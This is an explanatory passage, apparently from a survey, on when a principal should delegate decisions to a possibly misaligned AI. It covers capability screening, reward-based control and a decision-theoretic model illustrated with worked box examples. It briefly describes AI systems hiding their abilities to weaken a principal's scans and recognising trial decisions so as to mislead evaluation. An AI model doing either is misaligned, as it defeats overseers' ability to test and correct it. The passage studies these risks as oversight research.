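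If stronger AIs are better aligned, the designer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their strength. Weaker AIs can't fake strength, so the designer does as well as if it knew each AI's type. Testing an AI's abilities before deciding its permissions is therefore least useful for systems that become less aligned as they become more capable, which are the systems a developer most needs to test.

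An AI may hide how well it can investigate, just as it might hide other abilities, and so lead a principal to design a scan too weak to stop it from investigating.

In most real delegations, the rewards continue over time. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to cases where an AI's current behavior affects its later permissions. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but the designer may do best not to disclose everything the monitoring finds. The model takes the sources of information as given and leaves a delegate's decision to gather more information to other work. The theory of rewards therefore applies better to delegates that already have private evidence than to those that look for it.

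Unlike control through beliefs, control through rewards requires the principal to observe what the delegate did, and often how it turned out. It also requires the delegate to want the rewards more than whatever it gains by disobeying. Training can shape a model's behavior through rewards, but what the model wants after training is uncertain and may not be the reward.

### When to keep the decision

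If none of these methods is good enough, the principal can make the decision itself instead of delegating it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when delegation is worthwhile for a principal that is unsure about the delegate's accuracy, values and reach (the options the delegate has that the principal lacks).

The conditions for delegating every possible decision are very strict. Even if the principal and the delegate share the same goals, the principal must trust the delegate's expectations completely. This means that if the principal learned that the delegate expected any quantity to be at least some amount, the principal would have to expect at least that amount too. If their goals may differ, the principal would also have to agree with the delegate's ranking of the options after learning exactly what the delegate believed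 and wanted. Getting better at investigation can help a delegate meet the requirement on beliefs, but it does not bring the delegate's goals closer to the principal's.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut for 0. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Her delegate, Bob, can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box before he decides. But he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which.

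If Bob decides, Alice gets about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision. If he shared her goals, she would get 2.33. His evidence therefore raises her average by 0.33, and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42. But if Bob could see inside the box, Alice would get at least 3.17, even with the same misalignment. He would always leave the −5 shut and always open the 8, so they could disagree only about the 3.

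Whether better evidence helps or hurts the principal depends on where the principal and the delegate disagree. Alice and Bob agree about the extreme cases, so she gains when he can recognize them. In the running example, the principal and the delegate disagree about every safe task, so the principal loses each time the delegate correctly identifies one.

In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. Opening it blindly loses 12.50 on average, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob is more risk-averse than she is, but he can again rule out one wrong value, and she gets about 23 on average if she lets him choose. Herrmann and colleagues have her pay Bob a fee of 50, and their scoring method, which also gives credit for avoided losses, still favors delegation. If only her actual winnings and losses count, any fee above about 23 would leave her worse off than doing nothing. The example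 still shows that a misaligned delegate can be worth having if the fee is low enough.

A delegate that can reach more options than the principal can be worth having even if it knows no more. Suppose Alice can reach three boxes and will face one of them at random. If she opens only those that don't lose money on average, she can expect about 0.67. Bob follows the same rule but can also reach two better boxes, so he can expect 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating to him as long as his fee, or the damage from his misalignment, was less than about 1.2. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since an AI may have access to options far more harmful than any open to its principal. An AI that explores the world is likely to gain access to both better and more harmful options.

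To use this approach, a principal needs to estimate how accurate the delegate is, what it wants and what it might be able to do. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn these by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with its own. In early simulations, this led to the right choice. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. These results could also mislead the principal if a misaligned AI could tell which decisions were trials.
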